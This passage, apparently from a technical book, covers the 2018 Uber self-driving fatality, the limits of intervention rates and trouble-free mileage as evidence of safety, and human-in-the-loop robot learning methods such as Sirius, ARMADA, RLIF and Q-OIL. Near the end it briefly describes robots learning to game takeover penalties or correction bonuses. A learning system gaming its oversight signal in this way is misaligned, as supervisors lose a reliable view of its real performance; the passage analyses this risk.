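| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classifies her by turns as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle; never predicts that she will cross the car's path | Looking down |
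| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the driver has steered | Takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

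The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the program discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. The design also made no allowance for people who cross outside crosswalks. Its designers could have expected such pedestrians, since Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers told investigators that they encountered them.

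Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During the pause, the system checked the hazard or the driver took over, but the system gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then it could not. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in automated mode, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

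That left the driver as the main protection. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the collision.

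Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings, and they usually did so after someone reported a broken rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this driver, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

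She was alone in the car because Uber had dropped the second crew member about five months earlier. Uber said that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person and that the change let it put more cars on the road. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees had raised safety concerns about the change. It removed a second observer and gave the remaining driver, who now had to enter the notes herself, a reason to look away from the road.

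The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because of her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its drivers weakly and failing to deal with their growing inattention. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing causes. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan at the time.

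### The 13-mile figure

Within days of the crash, newspapers were using Uber's intervention rate to explain it. In *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, Wakabayashi (2018) reported for The New York Times that Uber was "struggling to meet its target of 13 miles" per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo averaged nearly 5,600 in California. He relied on about 100 pages of company documents and two people familiar with the operation. Boing Boing then treated the target as an average, writing that the cars needed a person every 13 miles, but if Uber was struggling to reach 13, its actual figure was probably lower.

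Waymo's figure was over 400 times higher than Uber's 13-mile target, but the two may not be comparable. Waymo left out routine disengagements, while Uber's records from a year earlier had counted interventions of every kind, and the target may have used the same broad count. If so, the target was also about ten times better than Uber's 2017 result on the university loop. Uber's cars still had obvious problems, and Wakabayashi describes trouble near roadworks and tall vehicles. The rate was a reason to supervise the cars closely, but nobody could have learned from it that the person in the driver's seat was watching television.

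### Why rare failures are harder to catch

Even if Uber had met its target of 13 miles per intervention, a driver on the 11.2-mile loop in Tempe would have gone slightly more than one lap between interventions, or 39 minutes at an average of 20 miles an hour. At the same speed, Waymo's 5,600 miles between counted disengagements would take 280 hours, or 35 eight-hour shifts, and its 29,945 miles in 2020 would take about 187 shifts. Waymo's drivers took control more often than that, because these figures exclude routine disengagements, but they might work for months without a disengagement that counted.

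Psychologists call the resulting lapse in attention automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine less carefully than one should, typically because it rarely fails. The NTSB cites studies of it in simulated industrial control and air traffic control, and in aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also cites Davies and Parasuraman (1982) for the finding that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails. According to the same review, complex tasks produce more complacency than simple ones, and watching a city street for several hours is a complex task.

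One crash cannot show how much this effect contributed to the Tempe driver's behaviour. She had put her phone in the console before she left the garage, so her attention did not merely drift during the trip. But she had already completed the same loop 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB regarded her long distraction as a typical result of complacency.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor whenever the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and kept the cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour.

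Complacency distorts the intervention rate too, because the rate includes only the failures that somebody noticed. If a car makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and its drivers catch 99% of them, they intervene 990 times and miss 10 mistakes. Suppose engineers then improve the software until it makes only 100 such mistakes over the same distance, but the drivers, who now have little to do, catch only 90%. Recorded interventions fall elevenfold, to 90, but the drivers still miss 10 mistakes. Most missed mistakes do no harm because the road happens to be clear, so they go unrecorded. In Tempe, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without an intervention before it hit Herzberg, and those minutes would have improved Uber's rate.

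## How much trouble-free operation it takes to show safety (2016–2020)

A run of nineteen minutes without an intervention, as in Tempe, is far too short to show that a car is safe. The length needed depends on how rare the failure is.

Suppose a car has the same small chance of failing, λ, in every mile. Its chance of getting through one mile is 1 − λ, and its chance of getting through n miles in a row is

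(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn).

A claim at 95% confidence needs a run so long that a car with failure rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

A developer therefore needs about 3 million miles without a failure to support the claim that its car fails less than once in a million miles. After n miles without a failure, the car's failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n per mile. This upper limit is not necessarily the most likely rate, since a perfect car would produce the same record.

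The rule works for hours as well as miles. If a packing robot has run for 1,000 hours without crushing an order, it may still crush up to 3 orders per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. A customer who runs ten such robots for 8 hours a day could then find a crushed order about every four working days. To rule out more than one per 1,000 hours, the customer needs 3,000 hours without a crushed order, which ten identical robots can accumulate by running 300 hours each.

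### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's whole fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

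Real cars will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate, or to show that this rate is lower than that of human drivers.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
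| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the second row follow from how much a count varies by chance. If a fleet has x failures, chance could easily have moved that count up or down by about twice the square root of x. For this margin to be 20% of the count, x has to be about 96, and at the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

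To show a 20% improvement, the developer has to distinguish a rate of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles from a rate of 1.09. Over 5 billion miles, that is a difference between about 43 deaths and 54. Even if the cars are 20% safer, they have only a 50% chance of passing the test at that distance. The 11 billion miles in the table raise the chance to 80%. For a 5% improvement, reaching the same chance takes 215 billion miles.

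Kalra and Paddock call these results optimistic because the calculations assume the human rate is known exactly. But that rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and they cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises models of this kind for using the normal, bell-shaped distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula, and it matters little when the expected number of deaths is 43. But it matters for very safe cars. For a 90% improvement, the formula behind the 5 billion miles gives about 31 million, which is too few, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

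Waymo says it had since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in the first row. But the rule requires a record without deaths. *More On Robotaxis* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, quotes an article in which David Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles. Waymo was not directly responsible for either, but both belong in the comparison because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

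The same reasoning covers a record with a few failures, at the price of a longer distance:

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed | At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ λ | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ λ | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ λ | 578 million |

Phil Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Zipper that clear comparisons would take about 2 billion miles. Trent Victor of Waymo agreed that the company did not yet have enough miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

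### "Zero notable incidents"

On 22 July 2026, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". That record is compatible with a true rate of about one notable incident per 127,000 miles (380,000 divided by 3).

If "notable" meant a crash serious enough to report, that would be a weak result. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, American drivers have one reported crash per 526,000 miles. A fleet that crashed four times as often would still have had more than a 5% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. Tesla would have needed 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that its fleet crashed no more often than human drivers.

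But it is unclear what Tesla meant by "notable". Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* gives no definition, and its reporter could not immediately reach the company. The columnist Liam Denning, quoted in DSHR's Blog, pointed out that Tesla decides what the word means. Smart Cities Dive quotes Elluswamy as adding that any reports were of other vehicles hitting stationary Teslas. He had claimed "zero incidents" in April, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026).

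The calculation is valid only if someone defines a notable incident before looking at the record. A company that decides afterwards which incidents were notable can reach a count of zero with almost any car. If two of the reported contacts should have been counted, for example, the limit would rise to 6.3 ÷ 380,000, or about one incident per 60,000 miles.

MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) put Tesla's total at almost 2 million unsupervised miles by October. That would be enough for the comparison with reported crashes if no crashes had occurred over those miles.

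### From takeovers to crashes

Interventions appeal to evaluators because they happen often enough to measure. Waymo counted 21 disengagements in California in 2020. At the human death rate, the expected number of deaths over the same distance is 0.007. A test fleet with one takeover per 10,000 miles needs 96 takeovers to measure that rate to within 20%, which takes less than a million miles. Measuring a death rate that precisely takes 8.8 billion miles.

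To turn takeovers into a statement about safety, however, the evaluator also needs the chance that a takeover prevented harm. For crashes, the conversion is

crashes per mile without the driver = takeovers per mile × share of takeovers that prevented a crash.

Suppose drivers take over once per 10,000 miles, and 5% of those takeovers prevent a crash. Without the driver, the car would crash once per 200,000 miles. At 1%, it would crash once per million miles, and at 20%, once per 50,000 miles.

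A car that needs more takeovers can therefore still be safer. Suppose drivers take over a second car once per 1,000 miles, ten times as often as the first, mostly because it is slow at junctions. If only one in 1,000 of these takeovers prevents a crash, the second car would crash once per million miles without a driver. The first car, with one takeover per 10,000 miles and 5% of them preventing a crash, would crash once per 200,000 miles, or five times as often.

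Companies rarely publish how often safety monitors prevent crashes. When Tesla's robotaxis in Austin still carried monitors, Electrek reported that there were no such data. Without them, the robotaxis' crash rate could not show how safely the cars would drive unsupervised.

The conversion also depends on small numbers. To find the 5%, the evaluator might examine 200 takeovers from 2 million miles and conclude that 10 of them prevented a crash. Even if every judgement is correct, a count of 10 is so small that the 95% range for this car runs from one crash per 109,000 miles to one per 417,000.

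### Replaying the takeover in simulation

Nobody can observe the crash that a takeover prevented, so developers estimate it by simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area. The cars had driven 6.1 million miles in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, and 65,000 miles without them between January 2019 and September 2020. The team counted every switch out of automated mode as a disengagement, whatever the reason, and examined each one as follows:

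1. Give the simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, together with the sensor recordings. Run the same version of the software that was in the car, and let it drive on for a few seconds.
2. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it does, recalculate that road user's path with a model of how people try to avoid collisions. The model includes a reaction time and the limits of human braking and steering.
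4. If the two still touch, estimate the likely injuries from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

Schwall and colleagues give an example of why the third step matters. A Waymo car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and maintains speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the Waymo car slows down, and if the simulator repeats the recorded path of the car behind, that car runs into it. A real driver would probably have braked.

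More than 99.9% of disengagements ended without contact when replayed, but the team found 27 that would have led to a contact. Waymo's cars had also had 20 actual contacts, two of which would have been more severe if the operator had not taken over. Schwall and colleagues moved those two to the simulated group, leaving 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. The total of 47 is equivalent to one contact per 130,000 miles, compared with one per 305,000 miles for the 20 actual contacts alone.

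The simulated contacts also differed in kind from the actual ones. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, often while it was stopped at a light, and an operator can do little to prevent that. Only one actual contact was an angled collision, which typically happens when vehicles cross or turn at a junction, compared with 14 of the 29 simulated contacts. Eight contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle, and five of these were simulated, including the most severe, in which another driver turned left across the Waymo car's path. A record of actual crashes would have left out most of the dangerous situations, because the operators had prevented a collision. Nearly all 47 contacts involved a mistake or a traffic violation by another road user.

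None of the actual or simulated contacts reached the two highest classes of injury. By the rule of 3, after zero such collisions in 6.1 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as one per 2 million miles. Schwall and colleagues also write that the distance was too short for meaningful conclusions about severe collisions.

The share of harmful takeovers applies only to the kind of takeover it was calculated from. If 27 simulated contacts came from less than 0.1% of disengagements, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo's California figure for the same year, 13,219 miles per disengagement, leaves out routine disengagements. Applying the Phoenix share to the California figure would give one contact per 13 million miles, roughly 60 times better than the replays indicated.

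### When the assumptions fail

The rule of 3 assumes a constant failure rate, so its result holds only for the mix of conditions in the record. Suppose a car never fails on dry roads but fails once per 10,000 miles in heavy rain. After 300,000 dry miles without a failure, the rule would put its failure rate at no more than one per 100,000 miles, and the first few rainy weeks could prove that wrong. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix did not operate in heavy rain or dust storms, so their record does not cover either. Similarly, a packing robot's 1,000 trouble-free hours apply only to the products it handled in that time.

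A comparison with human drivers also has to cover similar roads. The Phoenix cars drove only on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles an hour, while Kalra and Paddock's human rate includes motorways and country roads, as well as motorcycles. DSHR's Blog quotes Henry Liu, a professor who studies self-driving cars, making the same objection to later comparisons between Waymo and human drivers. Most of Waymo's miles had been on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less.

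Developers also change the software long before they have driven 275 million miles. Strictly, the mile count restarts at zero with each new version. Developers can count the old miles only if they assume the new version is no worse, but an update that fixes one fault may introduce another. Schwall and colleagues replayed each disengagement with the software the car was running at the time, so their results describe the cars of 2019. They explain that the latest version would have made the results misleading, because Waymo had used those same disengagements to improve it.

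The simulation may be wrong in either direction. A real driver might have swerved where the model didn't, or might have been looking at a phone when the model braked. Waymo's models gave a single response to each situation rather than a range. For a simulated head-on collision with a car on the wrong side of the road, the team had to assume the other driver was too tired or impaired to react.

Errors in the replays that showed no contact matter most because there were so many of these replays. If the simulator wrongly cleared only one in 1,000 of more than 27,000 disengagements, it missed at least 27 contacts, as many as it found. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo checked parts of the simulator against real cars on a closed course, testing, for example, whether a car brakes as hard as the simulation predicts. However, a braking test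 can't show whether Waymo's own models of how other people behave are right. The same document states that neither simulation alone nor driving alone is enough for a confident decision about readiness.

Finally, converting takeovers into a crash rate assumes that the driver catches every dangerous moment. If the drivers in the earlier example catch only 80% of would-be crashes, the car would crash once per 160,000 miles without them, not once per 200,000. Adding the actual crashes to the simulated ones, as Schwall and colleagues did, corrects for this on average, because a danger the driver misses ends as it would have in an empty car. The correction often fails over short distances. If drivers consistently miss a fault that kills someone once in 10 million miles, a test of 1 million miles has about a 90% chance of ending without a death, in which case the fault will appear in neither the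 takeovers nor the crashes.

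## Turning human takeovers into training data (from 2018)

Developers can replay human takeovers to estimate a crash rate, and can also use them to train the next version of the policy. When pilots tried DAgger on a drone, they had to label each turn with a joystick that had no effect on the flight. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues published in 2018, lets the person control the machine instead. The policy acts until the person decides to take over. The person then steers the machine out of trouble and hands control back, and the policy trains on the person's actions.

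Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, write this arrangement as a single formula. Let I(s) be 1 in the states where the person has control and 0 everywhere else. The team of person and robot then acts according to

π_team(a | s) = I(s) · π_person(a | s) + (1 − I(s)) · π_robot(a | s).

The average of I over a shift is the share of time under human control, one of the four rates from the packing robot's shift. Training aims to make π_robot succeed more often and to lower that average.

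A person in control can see the effect of each movement, but the method yields fewer labels than DAgger because the person provides none while the policy is acting. If an operator watches a robot for ten minutes without intervening, the recording shows only that the operator found its behaviour tolerable.

### Who decides when to hand over

With HG-DAgger, someone has to watch the machine all the time. Other methods use a program to determine when a person should take over, so the person can do something else until the robot requests help. Chernova and Veloso's simulated car did this with a confidence threshold. ThriftyDAgger (2021) tests for novelty and risk. To measure novelty, it trains several copies of the policy and compares their actions, which tend to be similar in situations that are common in the training data. A wide spread therefore suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. Risk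 is the estimated chance that the attempt will fail. The robot requests help when either value passes its threshold, and the person hands back control once the policy's proposed action is close enough to what the person is doing.

The developer of a ThriftyDAgger robot also sets how often it should request help. If the robot spends 5% of its time under human control, that may reflect how much human time the developer allowed more than how good the policy is.

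The copies can agree and still be wrong. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows this in a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the human supervisor judged a takeover necessary, but the spread between the copies gave no warning. Later, when the policy was more proficient, the spread triggered a request on a curve the car could already handle.

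Their own method, AIM, learns when to request help from a person's earlier takeovers. It starts with a period of ordinary human-gated training. A network then learns to give a score to each combination of situation and action:

- The person's own action gets a target score of −1, because a supervisor has no reason to interrupt it.
- The policy's action in the same situation gets a target of +1 if it differs too much from the person's, meaning that the squared difference is greater than a limit ε.

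Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.05. If the person steers 0.5 where the policy would have steered 0.1, the squared difference is 0.16, which is above ε, so the policy's action gets a target score of +1. After more training, the policy steers 0.4 and the squared difference is 0.01, which is below ε, so training no longer pushes the score up. Another training term spreads scores backwards in time, so the robot can request help shortly before a mistake.

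| Method | The person takes control when | The policy resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person sees a need | The person judges that the policy can continue |
| ThriftyDAgger | The situation is too novel or too risky | The two actions are close enough |
| AIM | The learned score passes a threshold | The squared difference between the two actions is at most ε |

In simulated driving and grid puzzles, Cai and colleagues report that AIM improved on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in takeover burden and learning efficiency. AIM requests help less often as the policy's actions approach the person's. The request rate therefore measures agreement rather than competence, and AIM may request help over a harmless difference.

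### Sirius: giving each moment a weight

Most of the recording from a day of supervised work shows the robot acting acceptably. A small part shows it making mistakes, and another small part shows a person correcting them. Ordinary behaviour cloning would copy all of it equally, including the mistakes.

Liu and colleagues built a system called Sirius that sorts the recording into four classes and gives each class its own weight. It looks for the policy that will

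maximise the average of w(s, a, c) · log π(a | s),

where a is the recorded action in state s, c is the class of that moment, and log π(a | s) is higher the more probable the policy makes that action. The weight is

w = P\*(c) ÷ P(c),

where P(c) is the share of the recording that belongs to class c, and P\*(c) is the share it should have in training. Corrections always get half. The robot's last 15 actions before a takeover get nothing, demonstrations keep their natural share, and the robot's other actions get whatever remains. For an imaginary set of recordings, the weights work out as follows:

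| Class | Share of the recording | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Corrections during takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The robot's last 15 actions before each takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| The robot's other actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

A moment of correction counts about 11 times as much as a moment of ordinary robot work. Demonstrations count about twice as much as ordinary robot work, but only because the robot's own actions now have less weight.

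Sirius ignores the 15 actions before each takeover because they presumably prompted the person to step in. They span about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time in the experiments. With a slower operator, some of the mistakes would stay in the training data as good examples, while a faster one would cause the program to throw away actions that were fine.

In simulation, the policy did best when corrections made up half of the training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a smaller share underuses the corrections and a larger one leaves too little variety. Removing the special treatment of any class made the policy worse.

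While the robot performs the task with the current policy, a computer trains the next one on all the data collected so far. The robot switches to the new policy at the start of the next round.

#### The tasks and results

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four tasks with a one-armed robot, two in simulation and two on a real robot. In one simulated task, the robot fitted a square nut over a column. In the other, it put a hook into a small hole and hung a wrench on it. The real robot placed two gears on their shafts in one task, and in the other it opened a drawer, put a coffee pod into a holder and closed the drawer. They trained the first policy for each task on 30 to 80 demonstrations, then ran three rounds of work and retraining. Each round lasted until the operator's corrections amounted to a third of the initial demonstration data.

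With the operator's help, the robot completed every task, so a customer could have had reliable service from the first day, even though the policy itself was still unreliable. Liu and colleagues also ran the policy without help after each round to see how good it was.

On this test, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks after three rounds. Its reported gains over the best earlier methods were 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. The main competing method was Intervention Weighted Regression, which also gives corrections more weight but treats demonstrations, good robot actions and the moments before a takeover as one class.

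The simulated result is more reliable because it comes from three training runs, with 100 attempts for each saved version of a policy. On the real robot, each method had one training run and 32 final attempts. A policy that succeeds in 24 of 32 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from under 60% to over 85%, so the 27% gap is an imprecise estimate of the advantage.

The operator's workload, measured as the share of recorded moments under human control, fell from round to round with both methods, but more with Sirius. On the nut task, takeovers became less frequent and shorter. In ten consecutive gear insertions with the final policy, the robot worked by itself most of the time.

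#### Which recordings are worth keeping

By the third round, the simulated nut task had produced more than 3,000 recorded attempts. Liu and colleagues tried keeping only 500 and compared five rules for choosing which to discard. Discarding the attempts with the fewest interventions first worked best. It matched or slightly beat training on all the attempts, and the policy reached a 90% success rate in half as many training passes.

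The attempts in which nobody had to help were therefore the least needed for training, but a developer who deletes them still has to keep a count of them to calculate the intervention rate.

*So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) similarly found that extra human data often improved a policy more than data the robot had collected by itself. A robot learns little from recordings of itself repeating what it can already do.

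### Fewer takeovers, fewer lessons

As a robot learns from corrections, it needs fewer of them, so each hour of corrections takes longer to collect. When a person controls the robot 30% of the time, collecting an hour of corrections takes a little over three hours. At 2%, it takes 50 hours, and a supervisor who watches throughout spends 49 of them collecting no corrections. One solution is to have a few people supervise many robots.

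Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, built a system of this kind. Each robot runs a failure detector that compares the robot's current attempt with every human demonstration of the task, using the policy's internal representations of the camera images. The detector matches moments in the attempt to moments in each demonstration so that the total difference is as small as possible. Its score is the total difference from the closest demonstration. If the score rises above a threshold set from earlier successful attempts, the robot adds a request for help to a queue, and the next free operator takes the oldest request.

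An operator can't correct some failures just by taking over. Once a robot has knocked over a cup of marbles, for example, it can't pour them into a bowl, however well someone steers it. ARMADA therefore rewinds the robot to its position when the score was last no more than a fifth of its present value, while a person puts the objects back. The operator then demonstrates the step correctly from there.

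Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius on four real tasks: pouring marbles, hanging a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Each task began with 50 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of robot attempts. They fine-tuned the policy (trained it further) after each of the first two rounds. In every round, the robot attempted each task 30 times to set the detector's threshold and 30 more times for evaluation, giving 120 evaluation attempts per round across the four tasks.

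Over the two rounds of fine-tuning, ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, while Sirius's fell by 8.8. The success rate with ARMADA rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The difference was greatest for the mug and the towel, on which Sirius hardly improved. When Yu and colleagues removed the rewinding, the gains shrank noticeably.

ARMADA also started from a higher intervention rate, because rewinding requires human help. A larger fall doesn't necessarily mean a lower final rate. A system that went from 60% to 36.7% would have improved more than one that went from 40% to 31.2%, but it would still need more help. The rise in the success rate is better evidence that ARMADA's policies improved.

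The failure detector also affects the intervention count. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% over the four tasks. They define accuracy as the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone. But in a separate comparison with two other detectors, the detector's accuracy on the mug task was about 80%, and it caught only 78% of the failures. When the detector misses a failure, no operator steps in, so the intervention rate is lower. A false alarm raises the rate, as happened when a robot took unusually long to grasp a mug that it then hung up successfully.

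In another experiment, three robots folded towels at once in different surroundings. In the same number of minutes, they produced more than twice as much human correction as a single robot, and the resulting policy adapted faster to a new, fourth setting. Yu and colleagues therefore treat a busier operator as a sign of efficiency, which makes sense when the purpose is to collect corrections. A customer who pays for the operator's time would see it as a sign of inefficiency.

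#### Sharing people among robots

Hoque and colleagues generalized this arrangement in 2022 as interactive fleet learning. Several robots share one policy and a smaller number of human supervisors. A rule determines which robots get help at each moment, and the shared policy learns from all the corrections.

The rule for choosing which robot to help first matters because several may need help at once. If each robot needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more robots in a group of three will need it at once about 3% of the time. In a group of ten, the figure is 26%, so a single operator will often leave a robot waiting. ARMADA serves the oldest request first. A rule could instead give priority to the robot whose failure would do the most damage.

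Hoque and colleagues compare such rules by return on human effort, the reward the whole fleet earns relative to the human help it uses. If ten packing robots complete 6,000 orders with 100 minutes of help, they complete 60 orders per minute of help. If a different rule leads to 5,400 orders with 60 minutes of help, the ratio rises to 90. The second rule scores higher, although the fleet packed fewer orders and the robots may have stood idle for longer.

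An operator who ignores stuck robots lowers the intervention rate, but improves the ratio only if the time saved outweighs the lost work. The ratio still depends on how the developer defines the reward. For example, a fleet that earns a point for each closed box will score well even if some boxes contain crushed goods.

### Takeovers as rewards and penalties

The methods described so far train a policy to copy the person, including any clumsy corrections. Reinforcement learning can use the same takeovers without assuming that the person did well. A second network, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each action, and training shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimates.

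HIL-SERL, a system that Luo and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, trains real robots and lets a person take over while they practise. The critic learns from a store of experience that includes both the robot's actions and the person's. The reward depends on the outcome, such as whether a program detects a finished task in the camera image.

The robot need not copy the person. Suppose success is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces its value by 1%. An action that leads to success in 100 steps is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, while one that leads to it in 50 steps is worth about 0.61. If the person rescues the robot by a slow route, the critic learns that this route works, but it will give a higher value to a quicker route if the robot later finds one.

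RLIF, by Luo and colleagues, uses the takeover itself as a training signal. The robot receives a penalty when the person steps in, so the critic learns to assign low values to the actions that led to the takeover. When the person intervenes matters more than what they then do with the arm.

With that penalty, the robot is trained directly to avoid takeovers. That is a sensible goal if the supervisor steps in whenever the robot is about to break something. But if the supervisor tolerates crushed boxes and takes over when the robot moves slowly, the robot will learn to be fast. Its intervention rate will then fall under that supervisor, and someone else would have to watch it to find out whether its work had improved.

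### Are corrections good examples?

Sirius gives corrections half of the training, on the assumption that a person who takes over does the right thing. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs contained about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them corrections.

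To judge the corrections, the team separately trained a policy and a critic for each task until they performed well. The critic could estimate how far any action left the robot from its goal. By its estimates, the person's action was better than the one the robot would have taken in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, which at the low end is barely more than half.

The corrections were also worse than the demonstrations. After an average corrective action, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. The team also found that 30.1% of entire stretches of human control left the robot further from the goal than before.

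These figures depend on the critic, which learned from a program's trial and error. People sometimes gripped an object from the left where the trained policy gripped it from the right, and both could work. A critic with little experience of gripping from the left may underrate it. Participants also had to steer the arm with a small hand-held controller and two camera views, so some of the clumsiness may come from the equipment. A person who backs the arm away from an obstacle before trying again will also briefly seem to move further from the goal. Backing away explains some of the poor single actions, but it is a weaker explanation for the stretches that ended further from the goal.

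#### When people step in

Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people took over when the robot had made no progress, or had lost ground, over the preceding steps. The robot's action at the moment of takeover was usually no worse than its actions at other times. People seemed to wait until it was clear that the robot was stuck.

This supports discarding a whole stretch of actions before a takeover, as Sirius does, instead of only the last one. It fits less well with methods that assume a person reacts to a single bad action.

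Even so, progress explained only part of when people took over. The team wrote a simple rule that predicts a takeover when recent progress falls below a threshold, and tested it on data not used to fit it. The rule caught 61% of the moments of human intervention, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. Random guesses made as often as people actually intervened would have been right 8.4% of the time.

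#### Using a correction as a hint

The team's own training method, Q-OIL, uses corrections as hints about where to explore. It gives a small bonus to the actions a person takes during a takeover, so the robot tries similar ones and learns from the outcomes whether they were good. The bonus matters less as takeovers become rare.

With a simple bonus for corrections, the robot would learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. A critic normally passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it, so the moments just before a takeover would get high values. Q-OIL therefore uses two critics. One learns only from the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the correction itself but uses the first critic's estimate of everything that follows, so the bonus can't spread to earlier states.

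When a person takes over, RLIF penalises what the robot did beforehand, while Q-OIL rewards what the person does next.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, with 8,000 steps of training for the easier task and 12,000 for the harder one. Q-OIL had the highest success rate. HG-DAgger learned something, but HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within those limits. Q-OIL's developers chose the limits, and the comparison covers only short training runs, so HIL-SERL might do much better with more training.

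Q-OIL also improved large pretrained models on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The team compared it with a method that combines reinforcement learning with direct copying of the corrections.

| Task | Measure | Copying plus reinforcement learning | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Success (30 attempts) | 0% | 50% |
| | Training time under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
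| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Success (10 attempts) | 30% | 70% |
| | Training time under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

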